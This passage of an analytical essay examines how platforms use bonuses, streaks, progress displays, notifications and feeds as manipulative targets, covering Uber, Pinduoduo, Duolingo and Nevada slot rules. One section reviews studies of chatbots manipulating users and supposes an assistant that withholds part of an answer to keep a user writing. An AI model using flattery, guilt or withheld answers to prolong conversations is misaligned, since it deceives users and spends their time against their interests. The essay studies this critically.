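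There is better evidence that Uber tailors its offers to drivers' behaviour. In a February 2024 call with investors, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the company could improve its "targeting of different trips to different drivers", using their preferences and behavioural patterns. Shen (2017), in *Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers*, summarizes a New York Times report that Uber had employed hundreds of social scientists and data scientists to experiment with video-game methods and other psychological techniques for influencing drivers. According to San Francisco Public Press, Uber sends drivers alerts about hitting earnings targets. These reports give good reason to think that the company chose to use targets, but they do not show that it delays drivers who are about to reach one.

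Uber's denial about fares is more relevant to another of Dubal's concerns. She told Business Insider that if a driver usually stops after making $100 a day, the algorithm might offer her lower rates to keep her working. She would reach $100 in four hours at $25 an hour, but would need five hours at $20. The tactic would work only on drivers who work to daily targets, and Farber's taxi records suggest that most New York drivers don't. However, Dubal found that the drivers she studied organized their work mainly around income targets.

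The denial has mattered more since Uber changed its bonuses. Giles (2024) announced in *Quest Goals*, on the company's website, that drivers would now reach a Quest by earning a certain amount instead of completing a certain number of trips. With an earnings target, lower fares would mean a driver needs more trips to reach the bonus. If Uber's 2023 statement still holds, the company does not lower fares because a driver is close to a bonus, but it could still send her shorter trips or make her wait.

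Uber drivers choosing an earnings goal for a Quest see their qualifying earnings from the previous week. This helps them pick a realistic tier, but it may also give them a reference point. Someone who made $600 last week may feel that choosing a $500 goal means falling behind. Some of what drivers receive, including passenger tips, doesn't count towards the goal, so a driver who has taken in $210, including $15 in tips, has only $195 towards a $210 goal. Uber states this rule, so a driver who reads it can allow for the difference.

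### How often chance would produce a 45-minute wait

Suppose ride offers arrive at random at a steady average rate. The time until the next one then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance of waiting longer than t minutes is

P(wait > t) = e^(−t/m)

where m is the average wait. If m is 8 minutes, the chance of waiting more than 45 minutes is e^(−5.625), or about 0.36 percent. Among 10,000 drivers who each need one more ride, about 36 would wait that long even if the app ignored bonuses completely.

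A driver who completes 96 rides in a week also has 96 waits. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of them exceeds 45 minutes is 29 percent. She may forget a long wait before her 31st ride, but one before her 96th, when she is close to a bonus, looks deliberate. Drivers are therefore likely to notice and remember long waits near a bonus, and to conclude that waits are longer there.

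The average wait may also be longer at the end of a bonus period, regardless of any one driver's progress. Doug H points out in *Quest bonuses on Uber*, a guide for drivers, that many Quests end at the same time. Drivers who need a few more trips all go online, so each gets fewer offers. If this doubled the average wait to 16 minutes, 6 percent of final waits would exceed 45 minutes. Drivers can also lengthen their own waits. Doug H advises them to look for short trips when a Quest counts trips, and a driver who turns down longer ones will usually wait longer for an offer she accepts.

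None of this rules out withholding. Suppose the app held back final rides so that the average wait rose from 8 minutes to 24. About 15 percent of final waits would then exceed 45 minutes, roughly 40 times the share expected by chance. If a driver picked at random in advance had such a wait, it would be strong evidence of withholding. But Domingo's story reached readers because his wait was so long, and with enough drivers there would be stories like his whether or not the app withheld rides.

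If the platform withheld trips from drivers close to a bonus, mainly those drivers would slow down, whereas a shared deadline would slow down everyone working in the same area. Comparing drivers close to a bonus with drivers far from one, at the same time and place, would therefore distinguish these explanations far better than collecting more stories about the last ride before a bonus.

Even a driver who is not loss averse can have good reason to stay for the last ride. If she values her time at $20 an hour and expects to wait 8 minutes, waiting costs her less than $3 and brings in $100. If waits are exponentially distributed, her expected remaining wait is still 8 minutes after she has waited 40, so it still makes sense to stay. She may start to doubt that average as she waits, but with $100 at stake, staying is worthwhile even if the expected wait is much longer. If Uber were withholding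 rides, it would be exploiting her ignorance of that at least as much as any bias.

Doug H's guide says there is no conclusive proof that Uber slows down requests near a bonus. It also reports that many drivers who completed at least 95 percent of the required trips got the bonus by asking customer support. If this is common, a driver with 95 of 96 trips could stop there and ask for the bonus, which would make withholding requests much less profitable for Uber. These reports are only anecdotal, though, and Uber may refuse drivers who ask too often.

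### Dispatch and work history

Uber does say that a driver's record can affect which rides she receives. Its report describes a safety system called Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD). When a first-time user books a late-night ride from a district full of bars, the system may favour experienced drivers who have good feedback and have done many such trips. It could therefore pass over a newer driver waiting nearby, even if she needed only one more trip to earn a bonus.

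*Driving the Drivers*, an economic study of ride-hailing, argues that platforms' algorithms favour some work schedules over others. A driver's earnings in a given hour then depend on more than demand in that hour, so using the flexibility that platforms advertise costs drivers money. A platform could produce this pattern through fares, dispatch or both.

A driver close to a weekly bonus has usually worked a lot that week, so the effects of long hours can be confused with the effects of being near the bonus. If the system favoured people who work long hours, a driver with 95 trips might get her last rides sooner. But Dubal cites a study of Uber drivers in which hourly earnings fell slightly as people worked more hours in a week. That could make drivers near a bonus look mistreated even if the bonus had no effect on dispatch. A fair test has to compare drivers who have worked similar hours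 but have different targets.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent audit, covering 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers in the UK. It found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers earned less and spent more time waiting for jobs, and both pay and the allocation of jobs became less predictable. A 2026 report on dynamic pay by the TUC, the British trade union federation, draws on this audit and dates the change to 2023.

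Longer waits in general would produce more stories like Domingo's, though these main findings are not about bonuses. In the exponential model, raising the average wait from 8 to 10 minutes triples the share of waits longer than 45 minutes, from 0.36 to 1.1 percent. Drivers could be right that they wait longer for the last ride than they used to, even if Uber does not single out those close to a bonus.

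Gardner, in *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room*, compared offers side by side and reports that Uber and Lyft offered drivers different pay for the same rides. Comparing pay reveals little about who gets the last ride before a bonus. Outsiders have trouble learning more because the rules are secret. Human Rights Watch (2025) examined seven companies in the United States, including Uber, Lyft and DoorDash, and found that six used algorithms with opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay.

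### A free phone at 99.98 percent

A Pinduoduo promotion gave users 24 hours to cut a product's price to zero. They shared a link with friends or strangers, and each person who helped could reduce the price a little. Users got nothing unless the price reached zero, but Pinduoduo gained attention from everyone who opened the link.

In March 2022, a games streamer known as Super Xiaojie tried to get a Vivo phone worth 2,099 yuan (about $330) during a live broadcast. *Pinduoduo Denies Failure of Mass Bargain over Phone* (Zhang, 2022) reports that he invited people from several chat groups and said that tens of thousands of viewers helped. Progress reportedly reached 99.98 percent, which would have left about 0.42 yuan of the price, but he still did not have the phone when the session ended.

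Pinduoduo denied that the attempt had failed. It said the streamer had collected a coupon for the phone at 11:34 one night and that the phone was on its way by 9:27 the next morning. It also disputed the number of helpers, saying that not everyone invited had taken part. The streamer said that on 17 March he suddenly found a coupon letting him buy the phone for 0.01 yuan.

He did get the phone, but the delivery times do not show why progress stood at 99.98 percent when the broadcast ended, or whether someone without a large audience would have received the same coupon. Pinduoduo promised to improve the rules and explain them better.

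A progress figure can keep rising towards 100 percent without arriving if each step removes a share of what is left. Suppose every helper cuts 10 percent off the remaining price of a 2,099-yuan phone. After n helpers, the remaining price is

2,099 × 0.9ⁿ

which gets closer and closer to zero but never reaches it. The table shows the result. The 10 percent rule is only an illustration, not Pinduoduo's formula.

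| Helpers so far | Progress shown | Price remaining (yuan) | Next helper's cut (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2,099.00 | 209.90 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 731.88 | 73.19 |
| 45 | 99.1% | 18.32 | 1.83 |
| 81 | 99.98% | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Even if the app treated any price below 0.01 yuan as free, the user would need 117 helpers. With 45 helpers, she has removed 99.1 percent of the price but found only 38 percent of the people she needs. The first figure makes the target look much closer. Kivetz and colleagues' formula for the goal gradient predicts that she will try much harder if she judges her distance by the price. A company could therefore use accurate figures to mislead users about how close they are to a target, by measuring progress in money when they have to recruit people.

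### What the Shanghai court decided

A user surnamed Liu sued Pinduoduo's operating company after trying to get a free phone through a promotion. The app had told him that he had "already cut 99.1%" and was only 0.9 percent away. He had also paid 9.9 yuan for an "acceleration pack", which took 0.03 yuan off the price. Liu argued that Pinduoduo had defrauded him by sending misleading messages and hiding the real rules, which made him overestimate his chances. He asked for his 9.9 yuan back and 500 yuan in punitive damages.

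The Changning District People's Court in Shanghai ruled on 5 July 2022 that Liu had not proved fraud. Xinmin Evening News (2022) reports that buying the pack was optional and that the court thought ordinary consumers would not confuse faster price cutting with guaranteed success. Pinduoduo had advertised the pack as worth up to three to eight helpers, and the court considered a cut of 0.03 yuan roughly consistent with that. Liu had also failed to show that he received all six of the disputed messages before he paid.

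If three to eight helpers were worth only 0.03 yuan at that stage, as the judgement about the pack implies, each lowered the price by about 0.01 yuan or less, even though the app showed that the user had almost finished. The pack was therefore nearly useless for lowering the price, although its description in terms of helpers was accurate.

But the court found that Pinduoduo had breached Liu's right to know. It reasoned that, unlike an ordinary purchase, where a customer pays and receives the goods at once, the promotion encouraged people to keep putting in effort for 24 hours. The company therefore had to consider whether they could easily understand their progress. Pinduoduo argued that users could check the percentage against other information on the page, but the court said ordinary consumers would struggle to notice the discrepancy during the promotion. It called the progress display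 imprecise and ambiguous, and criticized an inconvenient link to the rules.

This nearly fits the definition of a manipulative target, although the court did not use that concept. The company chose a display that could make people overestimate their progress, and the court accepted that clearer information would have saved some of them time and effort. But the court did not measure how much the display changed anyone's behaviour or find that Pinduoduo intended to deceive. The ruling, as reported, also gives no indication that an algorithm learned to show progress this way.

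The court ordered the company to pay Liu 400 yuan. It reasoned that time, effort, personal contacts and mobile data have value that the law should protect, even when a user's existing property is untouched. The amount also reflected the company's degree of fault and Liu's reasonable costs in pursuing the case. The parties could appeal this first-instance judgement.

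## Feeds, streaks and conversational assistants

Pinduoduo's promotion gave users 24 hours to reach a target. A streak, the number of days in a row someone has used an app, gives users a new target every day. Someone with a 100-day streak on the language app Duolingo needs to complete one short lesson before the day ends to reach 101. If she misses it, the count goes back to zero.

### How a streak turns each day into a possible loss

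Suppose she treats her current count as her reference point. With the square-root value function used earlier for goals, adding a day gives her 1, and losing a streak of n days gives her −2√n. Doing today's lesson is therefore worth

1 + 2√n

to her, on top of anything she learns from it. That comes to 5 when her streak is 4 days long and 21 when it is 100 days long. The lesson probably teaches her no more on day 101 than on day 5, but the streak gives her about four times as much reason to do it.

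Duolingo explains its streak in much the same way. Early on, the gain is the main motivation, since going from two days to three makes a streak 50 percent longer, while going from 200 to 201 adds only 0.5 percent. Once the novelty wears off, the company writes, "we tap into 'loss aversion'".

A streak also avoids the drop in effort that follows a completed loyalty card, because it has no final target and so no obvious place to stop. The user is always within one lesson of the next target, where the goal gradient predicts the most effort. The company's main risk is that she misses a day, because she then has no streak left to lose.

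### Experiments on broken streaks

According to the University of Delaware, the consumer psychologists Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch became interested in streaks through a man who forgot to record a regular activity one week and found the next week that it no longer seemed important. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) describes seven experiments on the effect of such records.

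In one experiment, people did four strength exercises and logged the first three in an app, but the app told some of them that it had not logged the fourth. INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, the researchers' summary, reports that 66.23 percent of people with an intact streak went on to another strength exercise, compared with 57.86 percent of those with a broken one. Everyone had done the same four exercises and knew it, so the difference came from the log alone. The log worked much like the two free stamps on the coffee card.

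That comparison does not show whether intact streaks encourage people or broken ones discourage them. Another experiment, in which people answered questions in Portuguese or Hawaiian, suggests that both happen. People with an intact streak were more likely to continue if the app displayed it, while people with a broken streak were less likely to continue if the app displayed the break.

Broken streaks had a larger effect when people blamed themselves than when they blamed something else, such as a fault in the app. The effect was smaller when people could repair the streak. Almost half the participants were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to keep or repair a streak.

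Loss aversion could explain these results, but so could a wish for a complete record. Silverman and Barasch argue that keeping the streak becomes a goal in itself, separate from getting fit or learning Portuguese. All but one of their experiments simulated an app, so most participants had no months-long streak to protect.

*Streaks to Success?* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of streaks, a field experiment in Peru. The researchers randomly assigned 60,000 primary-school pupils to different messages about an online maths platform during six weeks of the summer break. Some households received messages about the pupil's streak of completed weekly exercises. Others received personal reminders with encouragement, generic reminders or nothing.

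Without messages, only 5.3 percent of pupils used the platform, and those who did used it in 31.7 percent of the weeks. Streak messages raised the share of pupils who used it by 2.8 percentage points and the share of weeks in which they used it by 9.4 points. Personal reminders raised these shares by 3.8 and 6.9 points. Multiplying the two shares gives the percentage of all possible weeks in which pupils used the platform, which is about 1.7 percent with no messages, 3.3 percent with streak messages and 3.5 percent with personal reminders.

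Streak messages roughly doubled use, but so did ordinary encouragement. The personal reminders drew in more pupils, and the extra ones may have been less keen, which would lower that group's average. Streaks therefore may not be better at keeping pupils who have already started. Aulagnon and colleagues saw no sign that the streak messages discouraged anyone.

About 1,500 pupils took a maths test at the end. Those who received streak messages scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who received no messages, but not significantly higher than those who received other messages. Because so few pupils took the test, this is weak evidence that streaks improve learning.

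### What staff designed and what software learned

Duolingo's staff designed its streak and have kept changing it. They have run more than 600 streak-related experiments, according to the introduction to a Lenny's Newsletter interview with Jackson Shuttleworth, who leads the company's retention team. In one, changing the words on a button from "continue" to "commit to my goal" significantly increased how many people kept using the app. Letting users choose a target streak length also helped. Both changes lead users to treat the streak length as their own goal, which, on Heath, Larrick and Wu's account, would probably make falling short feel more like a loss.

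Keeping the winners of 600 tests resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, which copied the most successful learners. A company that does this could end up with a design that exploits loss aversion even if nobody there had heard of the bias. At Duolingo, however, people thought up the versions, and the company names the bias it is using.

Some of the successful changes made streaks easier to keep. A Streak Freeze protects the count when a user misses a day, and Duolingo found that letting users hold two increased the number of daily learners. The easier puzzles in Ascarza and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect. But Duolingo sells freezes for the app's own currency, so it also charges users to avoid a loss that its design created. People on long streaks have the most to lose by the formula above, but Lenny Distilled, a third-party digest of the interview, quotes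 Shuttleworth as saying that they should eventually get less flexibility.

Duolingo also claims that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times more likely to finish their course. This doesn't show that the streak helped them, because people who were already determined to finish would be more likely to practise every day for a week.

In 2020 Duolingo described a bandit algorithm that chooses which reminder to send each learner. A bandit algorithm is a simple form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly chooses from the same options and gradually favours those that bring the most reward. Here the options were messages that staff had written, and the reward was a completed lesson. The company first analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days.

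Learners with long streaks often do a lesson whatever the message is, so reminders written for them would look more effective than they are. The engineers therefore compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner. They also found that messages become less effective when repeated, so they made the algorithm avoid ones a user had seen recently. *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits* (Boykis, 2022) reports the results of the live test, in which the comparison group received randomly chosen messages.

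The algorithm learned which message to send, but not when. According to the digest of Shuttleworth's interview, a fixed rule set the reminder for 23.5 hours after the last practice. Some messages mention the user's streak, so the algorithm could in principle learn to send these to people who respond most to a possible loss, but neither account reports that it did.

Twitter (now X) used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send a notification. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system rewarded only for the next response would always send one. Even a 1 percent chance that the user opens it is better than no chance. But suppose that ignoring it makes the user 0.2 percentage points less likely to open each of the next ten. The total loss is about 2 percentage points, more than the 1 point gained, so a system that counts later responses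 should not send the notification.

Their system's state included how many consecutive notifications the user had opened or ignored, and its reward was the number opened, with later opens counting for less. In a 33-day test, the best version sent fewer notifications than Twitter's existing rules and slightly increased the number of daily users. Removing the filter and sending everything up to a daily limit increased daily users by 0.41 percent, about twice the best version's increase, although people opened a smaller share of the notifications. A learner rewarded for daily users over that month might therefore have learned to send more notifications.

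The table separates designs that staff chose from those that software chose. Aulagnon and colleagues relay the figure for the streak wager, a bet users can place on keeping their streaks. The last row comes from *HGenPush* (2026), which describes notifications from the Chinese video app Kuaishou.

| Change | Chosen by | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| New animation when a Duolingo streak grows | Staff | New learners still using the app a week later: +1.7% |
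| Two Streak Freezes | Staff | Daily learners: +0.38% |
| Offering a streak wager after a lesson | Staff | Users kept after seven days: +14% |
| Which reminder Duolingo sends | Algorithm, from messages written by staff | Daily users: +0.5%; new users kept: about +2% |
| Whether Twitter sends a notification | Algorithm, using staff's model of users | Daily users: +0.20%; notifications: −5.8% |
| Which video Kuaishou recommends in a notification | Algorithm | Daily users: +0.126% |

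The comparison groups differ from row to row, so the table does not show whether staff or software does better. None of the algorithms in the table could set a target or change how a streak works.

A streak is usually as transparent as a café's loyalty card, because users know the rule and can count the days. It also often serves their interests. Boykis, an engineer, concludes that Duolingo's reminders help her because she forgets her Italian when she stops practising.

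The case is less clear for someone who no longer cares about Italian and does the easiest lesson at midnight to keep her streak. She may still not be manipulated, since she can see what is keeping her there. A streak would come closer to a manipulative target if a company secretly changed what counted, or falsely told a user that her streak had broken and then charged her to repair it. Khan Academy, an online learning site, dropped its streaks because they could demotivate people, especially when something outside a learner's control broke one.

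### What feeds show when they rank by engagement

Most feeds have no explicit target, such as a reward after 40 more posts, that a user could approach or fall short of. But feeds provide the best field evidence on whether systems optimized for engagement give people what they say they want.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

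People rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets among them 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological set. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking, so for politics at least, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

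Ranking feeds by what people say they want has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets each person rated highest, it was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. The ratings also came from a survey that asked people to consider every tweet carefully, whereas they would normally scroll past many.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, participants arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than a random ordering did. This suggests that ranking by engagement can be a worse guide than chance to what people would choose on reflection.

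Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky received one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. The third feed reduced the influence of extreme users, and after the election, people who received it enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

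*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. It assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts and reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. They also slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties.

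People with the alternative feeds reported slightly worse experiences than those with the usual ranking, though one might expect them to be happier if that ranking worked against users' interests. A feed can show people things they would not choose and still be more enjoyable than a particular replacement, so a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want does not by itself establish harm.

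*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching users from a chronological feed to X's algorithmic one for seven weeks increased engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. The shift could be a side effect of the posts the algorithm favoured, so the study does not show the kind of user tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated.

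### How often assistants manipulate, and whether it works

A conversational assistant has more control than a feed over when users get what they came for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues' therapy chatbot remains good evidence that an assistant can learn from simulated ratings to manipulate the users most susceptible to manipulation. Three later studies tested how people or simulated users respond to manipulative replies, but did not trace how assistants come to produce them.

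*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of dark patterns, interface designs that mislead or pressure users, to language models. Its definition covers manipulation whether designers intended it or it emerged from training. One of its five categories is steering users towards longer or repeated conversations.

In one study, 34 people saw pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 situations. They readily noticed privacy intrusions and obvious commercial bias, but often missed flattery and wordiness or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. Some preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or convenient. The sample is small, but the study suggests that influence can be covert even when people can read the whole reply.

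*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as assistants in 1,000 invented situations, such as choosing a purchase or seeking emotional support. Each assistant received a hidden objective and talked for four turns with another language model playing the user. A third model scored 15 kinds of manipulation from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. Four assistants averaged more than 30. GPT-5.4 was about as capable but scored lower, so a capable model need not be highly manipulative.

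Flattery was among the most common tactics. Encouraging dependence was less common and emotional blackmail was rare, but these two were most strongly associated with simulated users giving in. Across models and types of situation, the correlation between total manipulation and users' resistance was −0.89. Because the assistants were given a hidden objective, these results do not show that they would adopt such tactics to keep people chatting.

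Experiments with real people give less clear-cut results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It measured how often the model used manipulative tactics separately from how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

People either discussed public policy, finance or health with the model or read one-sided information cards. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in both chat conditions. They told it to use particular manipulative tactics in one condition, but in the other they named no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, people could act on their views, including by committing money.

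The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but more frequent manipulation was not consistently associated with more success. This is a reason to doubt that the strong correlation in Yue and colleagues' simulations would hold for people. A language model playing a user may give in to the same cues that another language model recognizes as manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues also caution that their measure of success includes honest persuasion, such as changing someone's mind with a good argument.

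An assistant may manipulate users often with little effect, or rarely but when it matters most. For an assistant rewarded for engagement, that could be when the user is about to leave.

### Goodbyes and withheld answers

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and users often say goodbye to them before logging off. In the 2025 working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that about 37 percent of popular companion apps' replies to these goodbyes used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that the chatbot had something else to share.

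In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This could still mean only a few extra messages, since people normally write little after saying goodbye. But the researchers found that people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, which makes it harder to argue that the replies served their interests.

These results are good evidence that the tactics work, but they don't show where the tactics came from. A company could have instructed its chatbot to delay goodbyes, or the model could have learned to do so from engagement data or by imitating the way people talk in its training text.

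A hint that one more message will bring a reward is closer to a manipulative target than guilt is, because it makes the user seem one step away from the reward just as she decides to stop. Guilt makes leaving unpleasant but doesn't give her a target to reach.

A general assistant could do something similar by withholding part of an answer. Suppose a user asks which of three phone contracts is cheapest. The assistant could answer immediately, but it compares only two of them and ends by mentioning a surprising catch in the third, so she has to write again to find out which is cheapest. If the assistant does this repeatedly, the number of messages she needs becomes a moving target, because it keeps growing after she has begun.

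This resembles a near miss because she has almost got what she wanted. But her next message may well bring the answer, whereas a near miss on a slot machine doesn't help predict the next spin. It can be sensible for her to continue, as it was for the worker in Ely and Szydlowski's model. She doesn't know, however, that the assistant could have answered the first time. The case would fully meet the definition if the assistant withheld answers to exploit a bias, such as an urge to finish that outlasts her interest in the answer, and if she would have been better off stopping.

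An assistant that offers to explain more after a complete answer is not setting a manipulative target, because the user can leave with what she came for. Flattery doesn't set one either, though it can still be manipulative. An assistant that praises a weak business plan may keep the plan's owner chatting and cost her money, but it doesn't give her a level to reach or a shortfall to make up.

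## Writing rules against manipulative targets

In the late 1980s, Nevada gambling regulators had to decide how close to a win a slot machine's losing result could look. They adopted an unusually precise rule that did not depend on whether near misses keep people playing.

### The Universal case

In 1988, slot machines from Universal, a Tokyo-based company, came under review. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that about 15,000 of Nevada's 100,000 slot machines were Universal video machines programmed to show winning combinations on lines that paid nothing. If a player put two coins into a five-line machine, two lines gave random results, while the three lines the player hadn't paid for could show a jackpot.

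The hearing that followed was mainly about the pay line itself, where a win counts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*, a computer made jackpot symbols appear there much more often than random selection would, although the machines paid out no more often than others. The Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 to make Universal alter the machines, which made up nearly 10 percent of the 122,000 in the state.

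Universal's lawyer argued that every manufacturer did something similar, and all sides agreed that almost all slot machines mislead players to some degree. Three-reel machines had long carried more winning symbols on the first two reels than on the third, and jackpots often appeared just above or below the pay line. A lawyer for Universal's rival International Game Technology admitted to "subliminal inducements" of that kind, but said his company had not "toyed with the pay line".

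The best argument for drawing the line there came from Ed Allen, an engineer on the regulators' staff. He said a sophisticated player should be able to work out the odds by counting how often winning symbols land on the pay line. Suppose a jackpot needs three cherries, and a cherry lands on each reel once in 20 spins. The player can calculate her chance of a jackpot as 1 in 20 × 20 × 20, or 1 in 8,000. If the computer adds near misses until each reel shows a cherry once in 5 spins, the same calculation gives 1 in 125. The true odds are still 1 in 8,000, so her estimate is 64 times too high.

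The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Proposed Amendments to Regulation 14* (2015) preserve the older wording of the rule. Once a machine had selected an outcome, it could not "make a variable secondary decision which affects the result shown to the player". Each symbol had to have a constant chance of appearing in a given position, except in imitations of live games such as cards, which had to match the real odds. The selection also could not depend detectably on earlier outcomes, the size of the bet or the player's style of play.

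This rule would have prohibited the system described earlier that chooses which losing picture to show each player. It would still have allowed frequent near misses, because a manufacturer could make them common through its choice of fixed weights for the symbols. The rule was practical because an inspector could check compliance by examining the machine, without settling the long dispute about how near misses affect people.

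### Current gambling rules

Nevada's current rules are less specific about near misses. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) no longer mentions a secondary decision. It requires machines to display the outcome "in an accurate and non-misleading manner" and to make every possible outcome available at the start of each play. A machine must not change how it works because of its actual hold (the share of bets it has kept), so it cannot start to pay out less because it has already paid out a lot.

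The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) prohibit a machine from describing a jackpot as "Due" or "Ready to Hit" if that suggests better odds than the real ones. If a machine fixes the prize before the player picks one of several boxes, it may not then reveal bigger prizes in the other boxes. That would look like a near miss, even though no choice could have won more.

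Nevada has also relaxed a rule about changing odds. In a December 2025 draft, the Nevada Gaming Control Board (2025) proposed deleting a sentence that barred changes to a game's rules or odds after a player had started playing. The current regulation no longer contains that sentence. The technical standards instead require the rules of play to explain what can change during a session and under what conditions.

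Britain bans engineered near misses more directly. For online games, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 7* prohibits "substituting losing events with near-miss losing events". Games may not adapt their odds during play. The rules and odds can change only as the published rules provide, and a term saying that the rules "may be changed at any time" isn't sufficient.

Britain's Gambling Commission also bars online products from encouraging people to chase their losses or to keep playing after they have indicated that they want to stop. One of its examples is offering a free game to someone who has chosen to leave. Online casino games also may not celebrate a return that is no larger than the stake, a rule that covers losses disguised as wins.

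Britain limits one kind of target directly. Gambling companies often offer bonuses that customers can withdraw only after betting some multiple of the amount. Harris Hagan, a law firm, reports that a new rule caps this multiple at 10. A £10 bonus can then require at most £100 of bets, which would cost the customer £5 on average in a game that returns 95 percent of stakes. At a multiple of 50, the customer would have to bet £500 and lose £25 on average, more than the bonus is worth.

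### Three rules for targets in general

Most of the systems in the earlier sections are not gambling, so these standards do not apply to them. But the same ideas suggest three rules that could apply to a driver bonus, a puzzle game or a language app:

- **The distance rule.** Odds, offers and difficulty must not depend on a person's distance to target, once permitted factors are fixed.
- **The progress rule.** Displayed progress must equal true progress.
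- **The fixed-target rule.** A target must not change after effort has begun, and people must be able to decline it beforehand.

The distance rule can be written as

P(offer | x, d) = P(offer | x)

Here x stands for the permitted factors, such as a driver's location and the number of riders nearby, and d is the distance to the target. Two drivers with the same x should have the same chance of an offer, even if one needs one more ride for a bonus and the other needs forty. The rule does not apply to the reward, since a threshold reward has to depend on whether someone has reached the target.

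The choice of permitted factors can make this equation useless. Suppose every driver gets a bonus for completing 30 trips tonight, and the company lists "trips completed tonight" as a permitted factor, perhaps to stop tired people from driving. A driver with 29 trips is always one short of the bonus, so fixing x also fixes d. The equation then holds even if the system withholds rides from every driver with 29 trips.

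The solution is to change only the target. A tester could leave a driver's 29 trips as they are and randomly change her target from 30 to 40. The stronger version of the rule is

P(offer | x, do(target = 30)) = P(offer | x, do(target = 40))

where "do" means that the tester sets the target instead of merely observing it. This catches a system that reads the distance, but it can still miss one that has learned to use trips as a proxy. That system holds back rides at 29 trips because everyone's target used to be 30, and it takes no notice when one driver's target changes. To catch it, the company would have to change the target for a whole group and let the system learn again.

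The table shows the chance that a driver with 29 trips gets an offer within ten minutes under each of four imaginary systems.

| System | Target is 30 | One driver's target becomes 40 | Everyone's target becomes 40 and the system relearns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the bonus | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads the distance | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Uses trips as a proxy | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Limits tired drivers | 20% | 20% | 20% |

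The last two systems look identical until the relearning. Afterward, the one that uses a proxy starts holding back rides at 39 trips instead, while the one that limits tired drivers behaves as before.

Nevada lets casinos use an "identifier", a verifiable fact about a player, to decide which games to show her. The state's technical standards allow identifiers based on her accumulated points or rank, which could act as a proxy for how far she is from the next loyalty tier. The Nevada Legislature's *2019 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2019) go further and permit regulations under which payout percentages vary by "nondiscriminatory identifiers". However, the technical standards require the system to log the basis for each identifier it assigns, so an investigator could at least find out what it used.

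A workable progress rule would require companies to measure progress in units of what the person has to supply, such as helpers, rides or lessons. Pinduoduo's percentage tracked the price, even though users had to supply helpers. If a company can't know how much remains, it could show a range based on what other people have needed.

Some cases are borderline. A 12-stamp coffee card with two free stamps shows accurately that ten purchases remain, but it also makes a customer who has bought nothing look 17 percent finished. A strict rule would ban the free stamps, while a more lenient one would allow them if the card also stated the number of purchases left. Customers would probably still buy coffee faster under the lenient rule, but it would be hard to call that harmful when the purchase is so small.

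The fixed-target rule has to cover late disclosure as well as changes to the target. In Ely and Szydlowski's model, the payer never moves the target but keeps quiet about how far away it is. The rule should require the payer to disclose, before work begins, what it knows about the distance. It would still allow a target that changes under a rule announced in advance, as in the midterm reviews that Cetemen and colleagues analyse.

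The right to decline a target limits how much harm the target can do, as it did in the model of the language app. For this to work, the app has to offer the choice before it presents the target as the learner's own, and she must keep access to the lessons if she refuses.

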